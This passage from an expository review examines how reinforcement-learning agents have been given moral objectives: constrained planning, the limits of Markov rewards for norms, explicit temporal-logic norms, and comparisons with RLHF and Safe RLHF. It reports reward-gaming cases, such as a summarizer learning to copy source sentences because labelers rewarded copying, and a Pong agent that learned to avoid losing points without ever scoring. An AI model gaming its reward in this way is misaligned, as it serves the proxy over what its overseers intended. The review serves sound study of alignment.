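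maximize V^π, subject to ρ(π)

Svegliato and colleagues treat morality as an explicit constraint on planning, so no amount of task reward can make an immoral policy acceptable. Their system is given the Markov decision process and computes the best policy by linear programming rather than learning by trial and error. Researchers have since trained language models under explicit constraints as well.

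The three examples of ρ are simplified versions of ethical theories. Under divine command theory, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Under prima facie duties, neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. Under virtue ethics, every action must match one that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

Svegliato and colleagues simulate a self-driving car that crosses a city by streets, county roads and highways. The car can drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and each road has a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic. The researchers call the value lost by obeying the moral principle ρ the "price of morality". Because the task reward reflects travel time, this price is roughly the extra time as a percentage of the fastest trip.

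| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: never exceed the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command: also stay below the limit near heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
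| Virtue ethics: copy cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics: also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

These increases in travel time look large partly because the comparison is with a car that speeds everywhere. The first row shows only the time lost by obeying the speed limit. The second and sixth rows are identical, although one represents divine command theory and the other virtue ethics, because both restrict the car to the same speeds. The choice of theory evidently mattered less than which behavior the researchers ruled out. The largest increase, which almost doubles the travel time, comes from keeping the car off highways and away from places such as the school and the college.

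Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow two requirements. It should never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and it should commit a lesser violation at most once per trip on average. Each expert tried this twice, once by changing the reward function and once by defining duties and a tolerance. With duties, the experts needed 24 minutes on average. Every policy was as fast as possible and committed exactly one violation per trip on average. With rewards, they needed 45 minutes on average, and most of their policies were too aggressive or too cautious.

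The requirement considerably favored the second method, because a limit on an average is already in the form of a tolerance. Meeting an average exactly may require randomizing, as with the coin toss between the short and safe routes, but an MDP with an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that never randomizes. An expert who adjusted the reward would therefore tend to get a policy on one side of the limit or the other. A flat prohibition would have been a fairer test, since a large penalty can express it quite well.

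Constraints can also leave no acceptable policy. If the delivery robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody whatever it does, including standing still, a constraint that forbids any chance of a collision excludes every policy. A weighted sum would still select the least bad option. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider the model or the ethical requirements. When stakeholders disagree, they suggest combining several moral principles and requiring a policy to satisfy all of them. Each added principle, however, makes it more likely that no policy will.

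### Who supplies the moral objectives

In all of these methods, a designer supplies the moral rewards or principles. Ecoffet and Lehman decided that, for a deontologist, pushing the man was four times as bad as switching, and their agents could not change this ratio or their own credences. Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their credences as an ambitious goal for future research. They add that ethical rewards for realistic settings would need classifiers to recognize bodily harm, people's emotional responses and violations of laws or norms.

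In their 2021 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate reward specification, which turns ethical knowledge into rewards, from ethical embedding, which ensures that the agent acts on those rewards. They solve only the second problem, so the algorithm would still return a weight and a guarantee if the designer forgot to penalize throwing rubbish at the other agent.

Virtue ethics in the driving simulation comes closest to learning, because the permitted actions could be recorded from a real driver, although Svegliato and colleagues specified the exemplary kinds of driving themselves. They warn that their approach does not replace deliberation about which theory to use or how to represent it. They also recommend that the owner's manual state what a car's ethical framework leaves out, such as wildlife.

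Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, write that the reasoning behind much of this research treats moral good and evil as further goals for the user to specify. They call this reasoning sensible but very general, and find that the criteria for calling an agent's behavior moral are not always clear. Vishwanath and colleagues advise researchers to accept that existing multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behavior, and to focus on how objectives and constraints can represent ethics.

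## What a reward function can and cannot say about ethics

The designers of all these agents chose what the ethical reward could depend on, such as the number of ghosts eaten or pedestrians passed. In 2016, Abel and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning has "the appropriate generality required to theorize about an idealized ethical artificial agent". Critics soon described moral rules that an ordinary reward function cannot represent, and Abel and Littman later helped prove a more general limit.

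### Norms about the past

In an MDP, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. But many duties depend on something that happened earlier, such as a promise, a loan or an injury that calls for an apology.

Suppose the delivery robot borrows handcarts from a bakery and a florist and should return each to its owner. The state records the robot's location and whether it has a cart, but not who owns the cart. When the robot is outside the bakery with a cart, leaving it there is right if the cart is the baker's and wrong if it is the florist's. The reward function gives both actions the same number, so the robot either leaves the florist's cart with the baker when the number is high enough or keeps the baker's cart when it is too low. More training would not help, because the robot cannot distinguish the two cases.

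Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, make this argument against IRL with a three-state example. From A or B, the agent can only go to M, and from M it can go to either. One norm requires an agent coming from A to go through M to B, and another requires an agent coming from B to go through M and not return to B. The correct path is therefore A, M, B, M, A, M, B and so on, with the agent alternating its choice at M. But for any Markov reward, some policy that always makes the same choice at M is optimal, so no such reward singles out the correct path.

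Arnold and colleagues write that such a policy breaks the norms half the time, which seems too low. An agent that always goes from M to B obeys the first norm once, then arrives from B on every later visit and breaks the second norm each time. An agent that always goes to A breaks the first norm every time. If the agent goes to B with probability x, it breaks a norm on x² + (1 − x)² of its visits to M in the long run, so the best it can do is choose A or B with equal probability and break a norm half the time.

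They also direct the objection at the hidden-reward design of Abel and colleagues. A POMDP partly addresses the objection, because its hidden state could include who lent the cart, and the robot's belief would then preserve what it learned when it borrowed the cart. But somebody would first have to include the lender in the hidden state.

### Putting the past into the state

The standard reply is that an ordinary MDP can also make the reward depend on who lent the agent its cart, by including the lender in the state. Standing outside the bakery with the baker's cart and standing there with the florist's cart are then different states, and each can have its own reward. In principle this always works, because if the state contains the agent's whole history, any rule about the past becomes a rule about the present state.

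The difficulty is the number of states. If the robot uses ten items, each either its own or borrowed from one of 20 people, there are 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion, for every position of the robot. If the state contains the whole history, the agent never enters the same state twice and cannot apply what it learned in one state to the next. As compromises, Arnold and colleagues consider storing only the morally relevant history or grouping histories that are morally alike. Both require knowing what is morally relevant, and IRL does not provide that knowledge.

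Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that knowing in advance which past events a norm will depend on is almost the same as knowing the norm. This is a strong objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which is supposed to discover the norm. It is a weaker objection to a hand-written reward, because a designer who wants a robot to return what it borrowed already knows that the reward must depend on who lent the item.

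They also tested IRL on a robot that looks after a patient. On each step, the patient may signal that they want care or that they no longer want it, with a probability of 0.1 for each signal. The robot should give care only if the patient last signalled that they wanted it. Its state records any signal on the current step and whether it gave care on the previous step. In each of 500 trials, IRL learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. The resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

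Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to the state, which does not record the patient's latest signal once the step has passed. But a robot that has behaved correctly so far can infer that signal from its previous action, so it only has to repeat that action when there is no new signal. This behavior is optimal under a Markov reward that gives 1 for obeying a new signal, or for repeating the previous action when there is none.

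The more likely cause is that the inferred reward apparently depended only on which of the six states the robot was in, not on what it did there. In this simulation, the robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive regardless. The same action is therefore best in every state under such a reward, so the robot either always gives care or never does. It would then be wrong about half the time, which is the middle of the reported range.

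Their general argument still holds, because the robot's previous action is a poor substitute for memory. If the robot made one mistake or stopped to recharge, it would lose track of what the patient wanted.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a system could learn what to remember and what to reward at the same time, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, but they worry that such a system would be hard to interpret. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) takes a related approach, adding history to the demonstrations and searching for the most probable reward that depends on it. The method performed well when measured by the reward it inferred, and it compared favorably with an earlier method that could learn only binary history-dependent rewards.

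The handcarts also show why the queue of recent human actions that Wu and Lin proposed does not help with norms about the past. The queue for "outside the bakery with a cart" would include both people returning the baker's cart and people passing by with the florist's. If six of the last ten people left their cart and four kept it, the counting formula would give odds of 361 to 1 in favor of leaving it, so the robot would earn a bonus for giving the baker the florist's cart. If more of the florist's customers walked past the next week, the bonus could turn into a penalty, although the norm had not changed.

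### Rules about patterns of behavior

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of specification, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them.

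One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A rule of equal treatment has the same structure. Suppose the delivery robot visits Ann and then Ben, and can wait a short or a long time at each door. Either wait is fine as long as it is the same for both customers. Let a and b be the rewards for a short and a long wait for Ann, and c and d the corresponding rewards for Ben.

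| Wait for Ann | Wait for Ben | Equal treatment | Return, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Yes | a + c |
| Long | Long | Yes | b + d |
| Short | Long | No | a + d |
| Long | Short | No | b + c |

For any values of a, b, c and d, the two fair returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unfair ones. If both fair policies have the same return, the unfair policies have that return on average, so at least one of them returns at least as much as the fair ones.

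A designer who only wants the robot to behave fairly can avoid the problem by choosing one fair policy. If the robot earns 1 for every short wait and nothing for a long one, it will treat Ann and Ben alike. The limit matters when the designer wants to leave the choice between fair policies open, for example so that the robot can wait longer on quiet days. It also matters for IRL. If some demonstrators wait briefly for everyone and others wait a long time for everyone, a Markov reward that explains both groups equally well must make some unequal treatment just as good.

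A duty to do enough causes a related problem. Suppose the robot meets two people who have fallen and must help at least one of them. If helping the first, helping the second and helping both are equally good, the same arithmetic makes helping neither just as good. Abel, Dabney and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for each person helped meets this standard, with a return of 2 for helping both, 1 for helping only one and 0 for helping neither. But a robot that maximizes this reward will always help both people if nothing else is at stake, so the limited duty becomes a demand to do as much as possible.

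They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They ran one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The impossible cases are therefore not rare, but the experiment cannot show how many real moral rules would lack a suitable reward, because those rules are not random sets of policies.

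Another theorem, relevant to rules that should apply everywhere, shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* gives three reasons against representing norms as reward functions: rewards are difficult to carry over to new environments, Markov rewards cannot capture norms about the past, and people find reward functions hard to interpret.

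*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) narrows the result in some ways, describing it as a limit on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. The limit therefore depends on what the state contains. If the state at Ben's door records how long the robot waited for Ann, a reward of 1 for matching that wait is enough.

The same paper discusses a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both earn the same return under any reward function, so none can rank one policy above the other. But when people judge an action, they also consider what the person would have done in other circumstances, as Arnold and colleagues point out. If two robots differ only in that one would harm a witness, and neither ever meets a witness, their returns from the starting state are the same.

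Using several rewards also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some vector of Markov rewards. Two rewards are enough for Ann and Ben. The first adds 1 for a long wait for Ann and subtracts 1 for a long wait for Ben, and the second does the reverse. If the designer requires both totals to be at least zero, only equal treatment qualifies. Adding the two rewards would remove this constraint, because the sum is zero whatever the robot does. This is a better reason to keep rewards separate than the convenience of inspecting them. However, the paper does not provide an algorithm for checking its conditions.

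The 2016 claim is therefore defensible for the idealized agent it mentions, provided that designers can put anything they like into the state and use as many rewards as they need. But then much of the ethical work is deciding what the agent should remember and which comparisons it should keep separate, and a reward function does not determine either.

### When a reward counts as moral

Even if a reward produces the desired behavior, it may not be correct to call that behavior moral. Knoks and Slavkovik look for a criterion in metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what terms such as "right", "good" and "reason" mean across ethics, law and self-interest.

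"Right" and "wrong" usually express a final verdict and do not come in degrees, whereas one action can be better than another. A reason counts for or against an action without settling whether the action is right. Suppose somebody has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning on the way. They ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why they might feel they owe the friend an apology.

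Knoks and Slavkovik first apply these terms to an ordinary agent whose reward represents its own interests. An action is good for the agent in the short term if its reward is positive, and right for the agent if it belongs to the optimal policy. A step with a reward of −1 can therefore be right because it leads to a goal. They argue that calling behavior morally right requires a separate reward function for morality. Behavior is then moral if it belongs to a policy that maximizes the moral reward.

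They add that a single moral reward allows for only one kind of moral reason. Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 for helping somebody who has fallen and loses 5 for breaking its promise to deliver on time. Its total is 15, the same as if it had kept the promise and done a smaller good deed, so the robot cannot tell from the total that it owes anyone an apology.

Knoks and Slavkovik then assess three of the proposals. They approve of the "true" ethical utility function in Cake or Death because it gives meaning to the claim that an action is moral. But they think the agent's policy is moral only incidentally. Abel and colleagues say it is sensible for the agent to ask first because asking maximizes expected reward, but Knoks and Slavkovik think maximizing expected reward has little to do with whether a policy is morally right.

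Abel and colleagues could answer that the only reward in this example is the moral one, so the agent maximizes its expected moral reward. An agent that does not know which view of ethics is correct can do little more than act on its evidence, but it can still act wrongly. If the penalty for asking is high enough, the agent follows the policy it calculates to be best and kills three people, even when killing is in fact wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent's sole goal is to act morally. That is true of Cake or Death, but the robot in Burning Room also earns a reward for fetching an object.

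Their verdict on the orchestrator of Noothigattu and colleagues is harsher. The constraint policy learned from a reward that combines ordinary game points with a penalty for eating ghosts. It therefore represents neither morality nor self-interest, and they see no principled basis for calling any of Pac-Man's behavior moral. (They give the inferred weight for winning as 0.5507, but the original figures imply about 0.055. The argument does not depend on the difference.)

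The inferred reward in this experiment is a weighted sum, so a defender could separate out the moral part by keeping the large negative weight for eating ghosts and setting the other three weights to zero. But somebody has to know that the weight for ghosts is the moral one, because the demonstrations do not label it. If a neural network had learned the reward, there might be no separate weight to keep.

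A defender could also judge Pac-Man from outside by counting the ghosts he eats. Knoks and Slavkovik recognize this approach in research on normative multi-agent systems, which starts from stated norms and can call behavior moral if it complies with them. They don't adopt it because they want to know which parts of the agent could have a moral status. Their own criterion can give strange results. If killing is the ethical option in Cake or Death, the agent that kills three people counts as behaving morally, while a Pac-Man that spares every ghost does not. They acknowledge that the first example implies a very odd moral theory. Their criterion establishes whether moral terms apply to an agent's design, not whether its ethics is good.

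They prefer the ranked values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, because several reward functions allow for several moral reasons. They mainly object that the ranking never changes. Saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but a promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child. Under a strict ranking, even the smallest gain on the higher value takes priority.

Designers could reduce this problem by dividing the values more finely. They could rank preventing serious danger first, keeping promises second and preventing minor discomfort third, so that a child's welfare comes above or below a promise depending on whether the child is in serious danger or only mildly uncomfortable. But every new exception needs another value or a more complicated reward, and the designer has to anticipate it, as with written rules.

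Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement, the agent's own task, as a moral value. If achievement ranks above another value, the agent will sometimes put its task before morality. This is less troubling if only minor values such as comfort rank below the task, but anyone who makes this defense has to explain, on grounds other than the ranking itself, which moral claims are weak enough to rank there.

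### Norms written beside the learner

Arnold and colleagues are also concerned with what an agent can tell the people around it. A robot in a queue might have to say that it wants a ticket or explain how queues work, and it could do neither from a record of other people's preferences. They propose storing norms explicitly and letting the agent learn everything else. Each norm states that an action or situation is obligatory, permissible or forbidden in certain circumstances. The agent maximizes its reward using only the actions that best satisfy the norms.

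They illustrate this with a three-by-three grid and two goals. The agent is allowed to go to the goal in the upper right, but a norm forbids the one in the upper left, which is easier to reach and may have a higher reward. An ordinary agent would learn to go to the forbidden goal, while an agent with the norm learns to go to the permitted one.

In another of their examples, an agent with no norm against stealing can buy a trinket from a shop for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Leaving aside a small penalty for each step, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so the agent steals if p is below 0.3. It treats the punishment as just a loss to weigh against the gain, and an agent that learned from its behavior by IRL would learn to steal too. A designer could also penalize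 theft itself, even when the agent isn't caught, because the state records whether the agent has paid. The example therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen reward more than a limit on what rewards can express.

Explicit norms have a clearer advantage when the past matters. Kasenberg and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, which has operators for time. The duty to return a cart could be

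G( borrowed → F returned )

Here G means "now and at every later step" and F means "now or at some later step". A program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the norm is satisfied. For this formula, the automaton only has to store whether a return is outstanding. Combining the automaton with the MDP produces a larger MDP that contains exactly the history needed to check the norm, so nobody has to work out by hand what to add to the state.

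The extra states remain, however. Ten independent norms that each need one yes-or-no memory can multiply the number of states by 1,024. The formula above also sets no deadline, so the robot can keep postponing the cart's return without ever committing a definite violation. Adding a deadline solves this, but the automaton then has to count the remaining steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues also want agents to learn such formulas from behavior. Their algorithm searches for a short formula that the demonstrators violate much less than an agent acting at random would. It measures a violation by how many steps would have to be deleted for the rest of the behavior to comply, giving later steps less weight. Neglecting a patient for ten steps therefore counts much more than neglecting them for one, but an act of violence that takes one step would count as minor. Kasenberg and colleagues say future work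 must establish which norms are most important.

They tested the algorithm on demonstrators that had no norms and simply maximized random rewards on a four-by-four grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that followed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. This is encouraging, but they did not run the algorithm on the care robot, where IRL had failed, so the experiments do not directly compare the two methods on a norm about the past. They say the algorithm could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complicated.

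Other researchers imposed explicit norms on a learner from outside. The "restraining bolt" of Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues has its own sensors and gives the agent extra reward for complying with rules written in temporal logic. The "normative supervisor" of Emery Neufeld and colleagues checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms while the agent is running. They tested it on a "vegan" Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts.

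The bolt lets the agent plan ahead to satisfy a rule, but the designer again has to make the extra reward large enough to outweigh the task reward. A supervisor that filters actions avoids that problem, and a programmer can change a norm without retraining the agent. But if the agent learned to play without the supervisor, it may still head for the capsules and end up in a corridor with an edible ghost on either side. No harmless move is then available, so the supervisor needs another rule for choosing the least bad one.

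All of these designs also need a way to recognize the facts that their norms refer to. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their own method assumes the robot can tell when a patient has given consent, and add that IRL usually needs similar features. A neural network could learn to detect consent from raw sensor data, but the agent's compliance would then depend on a component that people cannot easily inspect, even if the norm itself were clear.

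## How closely the proposals anticipated reward models and preference training

Most developers of language models asked people to judge a model's outputs, trained a second network (a reward model) to predict those judgments, and used its predictions as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These developers did not write moral rewards by hand or add explicit norms alongside the learner. Parts of RLHF closely resemble the machine-ethics proposals, but the resemblance does not show that one led to the other.

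### A reward fitted to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach agents tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. A neural network predicts a reward for every step, and the predictions add up to a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The method assumes that the person picks the first clip with probability

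P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players.

Suppose the clip of the delivery robot taking the safe route has a total reward of 2, and the clip of it taking the short route has a total of 0. The probability that a person prefers the safe route is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the figure to 84%. Without this, one careless answer about an obvious case could distort the rewards, because the formula would give that answer a probability near zero.

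This model handles disagreement better than policy shaping, which turns a 60 to 40 vote for the safe route into near-certainty. If random answers are ignored, the Bradley-Terry model fits the same votes with a difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, between the routes' totals, and correctly predicts that 60% of people will prefer the safe route. If all 100 people choose the safe route, however, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows. The votes then don't determine whether the penalty for the harm should be 5 or 500, and its size depends on technical settings that keep the network's numbers small. IRL had the same problem with the person who always carried parcels by the safe route.

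In the main experiment, agents learned eight simulated robotics tasks without seeing the real reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, they nearly matched agents trained on that reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Most of the judges were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically answered in three to five seconds. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

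This was strong evidence that people's judgments could train far more complex agents than before. It was weaker evidence that the method was reliable, because each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers gave some of the feedback themselves, including all of it for the backflips. None of the tasks involved a moral judgment.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) found that people have to keep judging the agent's behavior while it learns. When the reward model was trained only on early comparisons, it sometimes captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

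### The same method applied to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Labelers saw four possible responses to a text and picked the best. The researchers built the reward model from the language model itself, so it did not have to learn to read from a few thousand labels. They then trained the policy on

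R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here x is the text the model receives, y is its response and r is the reward model's score. π is the policy being trained, and ρ is the reference model, the language model before this training. The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence of π from ρ. If the reference model produces a response once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy produces it once in 10, the logarithm is ln 100, or 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.46.

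Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. They also needed it to keep stories coherent and on topic, because some labelers judged only whether a story continued in a positive style.

For these stories, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labelers to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The model had learned what labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked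 for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow a broad class of written instructions. Labelers found the InstructGPT models' outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the models followed explicit constraints more reliably. The models are now outdated, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents their objective as the typical form of RLHF. It consists of the learned reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which developers have often already fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

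Developers have since added other sources of reward. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to choose between responses, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model using programs that checked answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

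Written principles bring back part of the approach that Abel and colleagues criticized, since somebody again has to say in advance what matters. But the principles are in ordinary language, so a model trained on a wide range of text can apply them to cases their writers never considered, which Briggs and Scheutz's robot could not do with its logical formulas. However, nobody can check the model's application of a principle as they could check a proof.

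### Doubt in training and doubt in action

The agent that Abel and colleagues designed treats the correct ethical reward as hidden and keeps a belief about it while it acts. Christiano and colleagues also represented uncertainty, by training several networks on different samples of the comparisons. They showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They write that choosing questions by the expected value of the information would be better, and they left this to future work. The agent in Cake or Death uses that method to decide whether to ask.

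The networks' disagreement affected only which clips people saw. The policy maximized the average prediction. In Cake or Death, suppose one network predicts a reward of 1 for baking and 0 for killing, while another predicts 0 for baking and 3 for killing. The averages are 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing, so a policy that maximizes the average kills three people. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each network's predictions before averaging them, which could produce a tie between the two actions. Even then, the policy would not ask, because asking is not one of its actions.

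The contrast is sharper when developers finish the reward model before they train the policy. Training then pushes the policy toward high scores, whether or not the reward model's training data included many similar responses. A KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the policy near the reference model, which gives it fewer chances to find responses the reward model misjudges. But the penalty depends on how unusual a response is for the reference model, not on how uncertain the reward model's scores are. A common response to a difficult moral question carries almost no penalty, even if the reward model has no good basis for scoring it.

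Collecting new comparisons during training helps. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy learned, using labelers' judgments of the new kinds of text the policy produced. The training program still generated the questions for labelers, and the policy could not revise the learned reward after training ended.

A chatbot can still ask its user a question, but standard preference training teaches it to do so only if the reward model gives such questions high scores. Labelers may prefer a confident answer over a question, even when the question would prevent a serious mistake. Abel and colleagues' agent would instead calculate the value of the user's answer.

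Christiano and colleagues suggest that one could see their work as an instance of cooperative IRL, the model behind assistance games, in which the human can only state preferences. This description fits the human's part well but the robot's less well, because the best robot in an assistance game chooses its actions partly to learn what the human wants.

### Distance from a policy learned from people

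Ethics shaping and the KL penalty look most alike in their mathematical form. Both compare the policy in training with a policy learned from human data, using the KL divergence in the same direction, but they produce quite different rewards.

The following table assumes that 95% of the time people help somebody who has fallen, and that 60% of the time they turn left at an ordinary junction. The delivery robot currently does each 20% of the time. The weights cₚ, cₙ and β are all 1. The thresholds for ethics shaping are 0.9 for a bonus and 0.1 for a penalty. Both methods use the percentages shown.

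| Action | People | Robot | Reward from ethics shaping | Reward from the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 95% | 20% | +1.91 | +1.56 |
| Drive on | 5% | 80% | −1.91 | −2.77 |
| Turn left | 60% | 20% | 0 | +1.10 |
| Turn right | 40% | 80% | 0 | −0.69 |

At the junction, ethics shaping adds nothing, because Wu and Lin assume that no ethical question arises when people's behavior is mixed. The KL term has no thresholds, so it pushes the robot toward people's morally unimportant habits, such as common turns of phrase, as well as toward their norms.

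Wu and Lin treat distance from human behavior as evidence that the agent is doing something wrong. RLHF penalizes distance from the reference model without treating it as a sign of wrongdoing. Developers expect the policy to move away from that model and use the reward model to decide in which direction. A language model trained on web text has learned from a great deal of cruelty and falsehood, and developers often use RLHF to make it behave better than that text. If they treated closeness to the reference model as ethical, they would reward some of the behavior they want to remove.

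The KL penalty has one clear mathematical advantage. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Nobody has derived a comparable formula for ethics shaping, where the bonus shrinks and may disappear as the policy changes. Suppose driving past the fallen person earns 1 more unit of reward than helping, and the reference policy helps 95% of the time. The best policy under the KL penalty then helps 87% of the time with β = 1, but only 26% of the time with β = 0.25. A designer who relied on the penalty to keep the policy ethical would therefore need to know how much task reward was at stake, as Wu and Lin's designer does when choosing cₚ.

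The formula also shows how the majority problem can return. The 60 to 40 vote produced a reward difference of 0.41. If the reference policy takes each route equally often, the best policy with β = 1 reproduces the vote, taking the safe route 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of taking the safe route rise to about 58 to 1. The reward model represents the disagreement correctly, but strong optimization turns a modest majority into nearly uniform behavior, as Wu and Lin's counting formula did before training began.

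### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

An ordinary preference label combines everything a labeler cares about. If somebody asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. A labeler who has to pick the better response must weigh helpfulness against safety, and two labelers may weigh them differently.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers also marked each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model R on the rankings for helpfulness and a cost model C on the judgments of harm. A positive cost means that a response is probably harmful. Training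 then solves

maximize E(R), subject to E(C) + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward:

E(R) − m · ( E(C) + d )

The multiplier m rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also process images, adds α · m · J to the logarithm of m at each update, where J is the average cost minus the limit and α is a learning rate. With m = 1 and α = 0.1, m rises to 1.22 if the average cost is 2 over the limit and falls to 0.82 if it is 2 under.

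Noothigattu and colleagues' orchestrator also keeps reward and constraint separate, but it chooses between two already trained policies at every step. The designer fixes the weight λ, and an observer can see which policy is acting. Safe RLHF trains a single policy on both signals, so they are no longer separate in the finished model. Its designer sets a limit on harm, and the weight is learned during training.

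A multiplier m gives the constraint a weight of m / (1 + m) if the algorithm divides the reward and the penalty by 1 + m, as in *Safe RLHF-V*. The orchestrator's tipping point of 0.22 therefore corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.28. An adjusted multiplier could have spared Noothigattu and colleagues some of their search for a suitable λ. In their game, however, the agent ate either many ghosts or almost none, so a multiplier might have kept crossing the tipping point.

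Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a fairly small language model, and trained it in three rounds. Between rounds they collected new labels and searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These are large improvements, but many of the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The fall reflects three rounds of new data as well as the adjusted multiplier.

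In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training other models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. GPT-4 judged the models with weights of 1 and 2 to be better than these, but still worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should allow an equally good policy. Adjusting the weight probably helps for practical reasons, because training can react to the current amount of harm and nobody has to guess the right weight beforehand.

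The limit applies only to the average cost of responses, so an especially harmless answer to one user can offset a dangerous answer to another. If the limit is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 can make up for one with a cost of 9. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter condition, under which no response could have a positive cost, but replaced it because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had kept broken norms separate from praiseworthy acts so that the praiseworthy acts could not make up for the broken norms.

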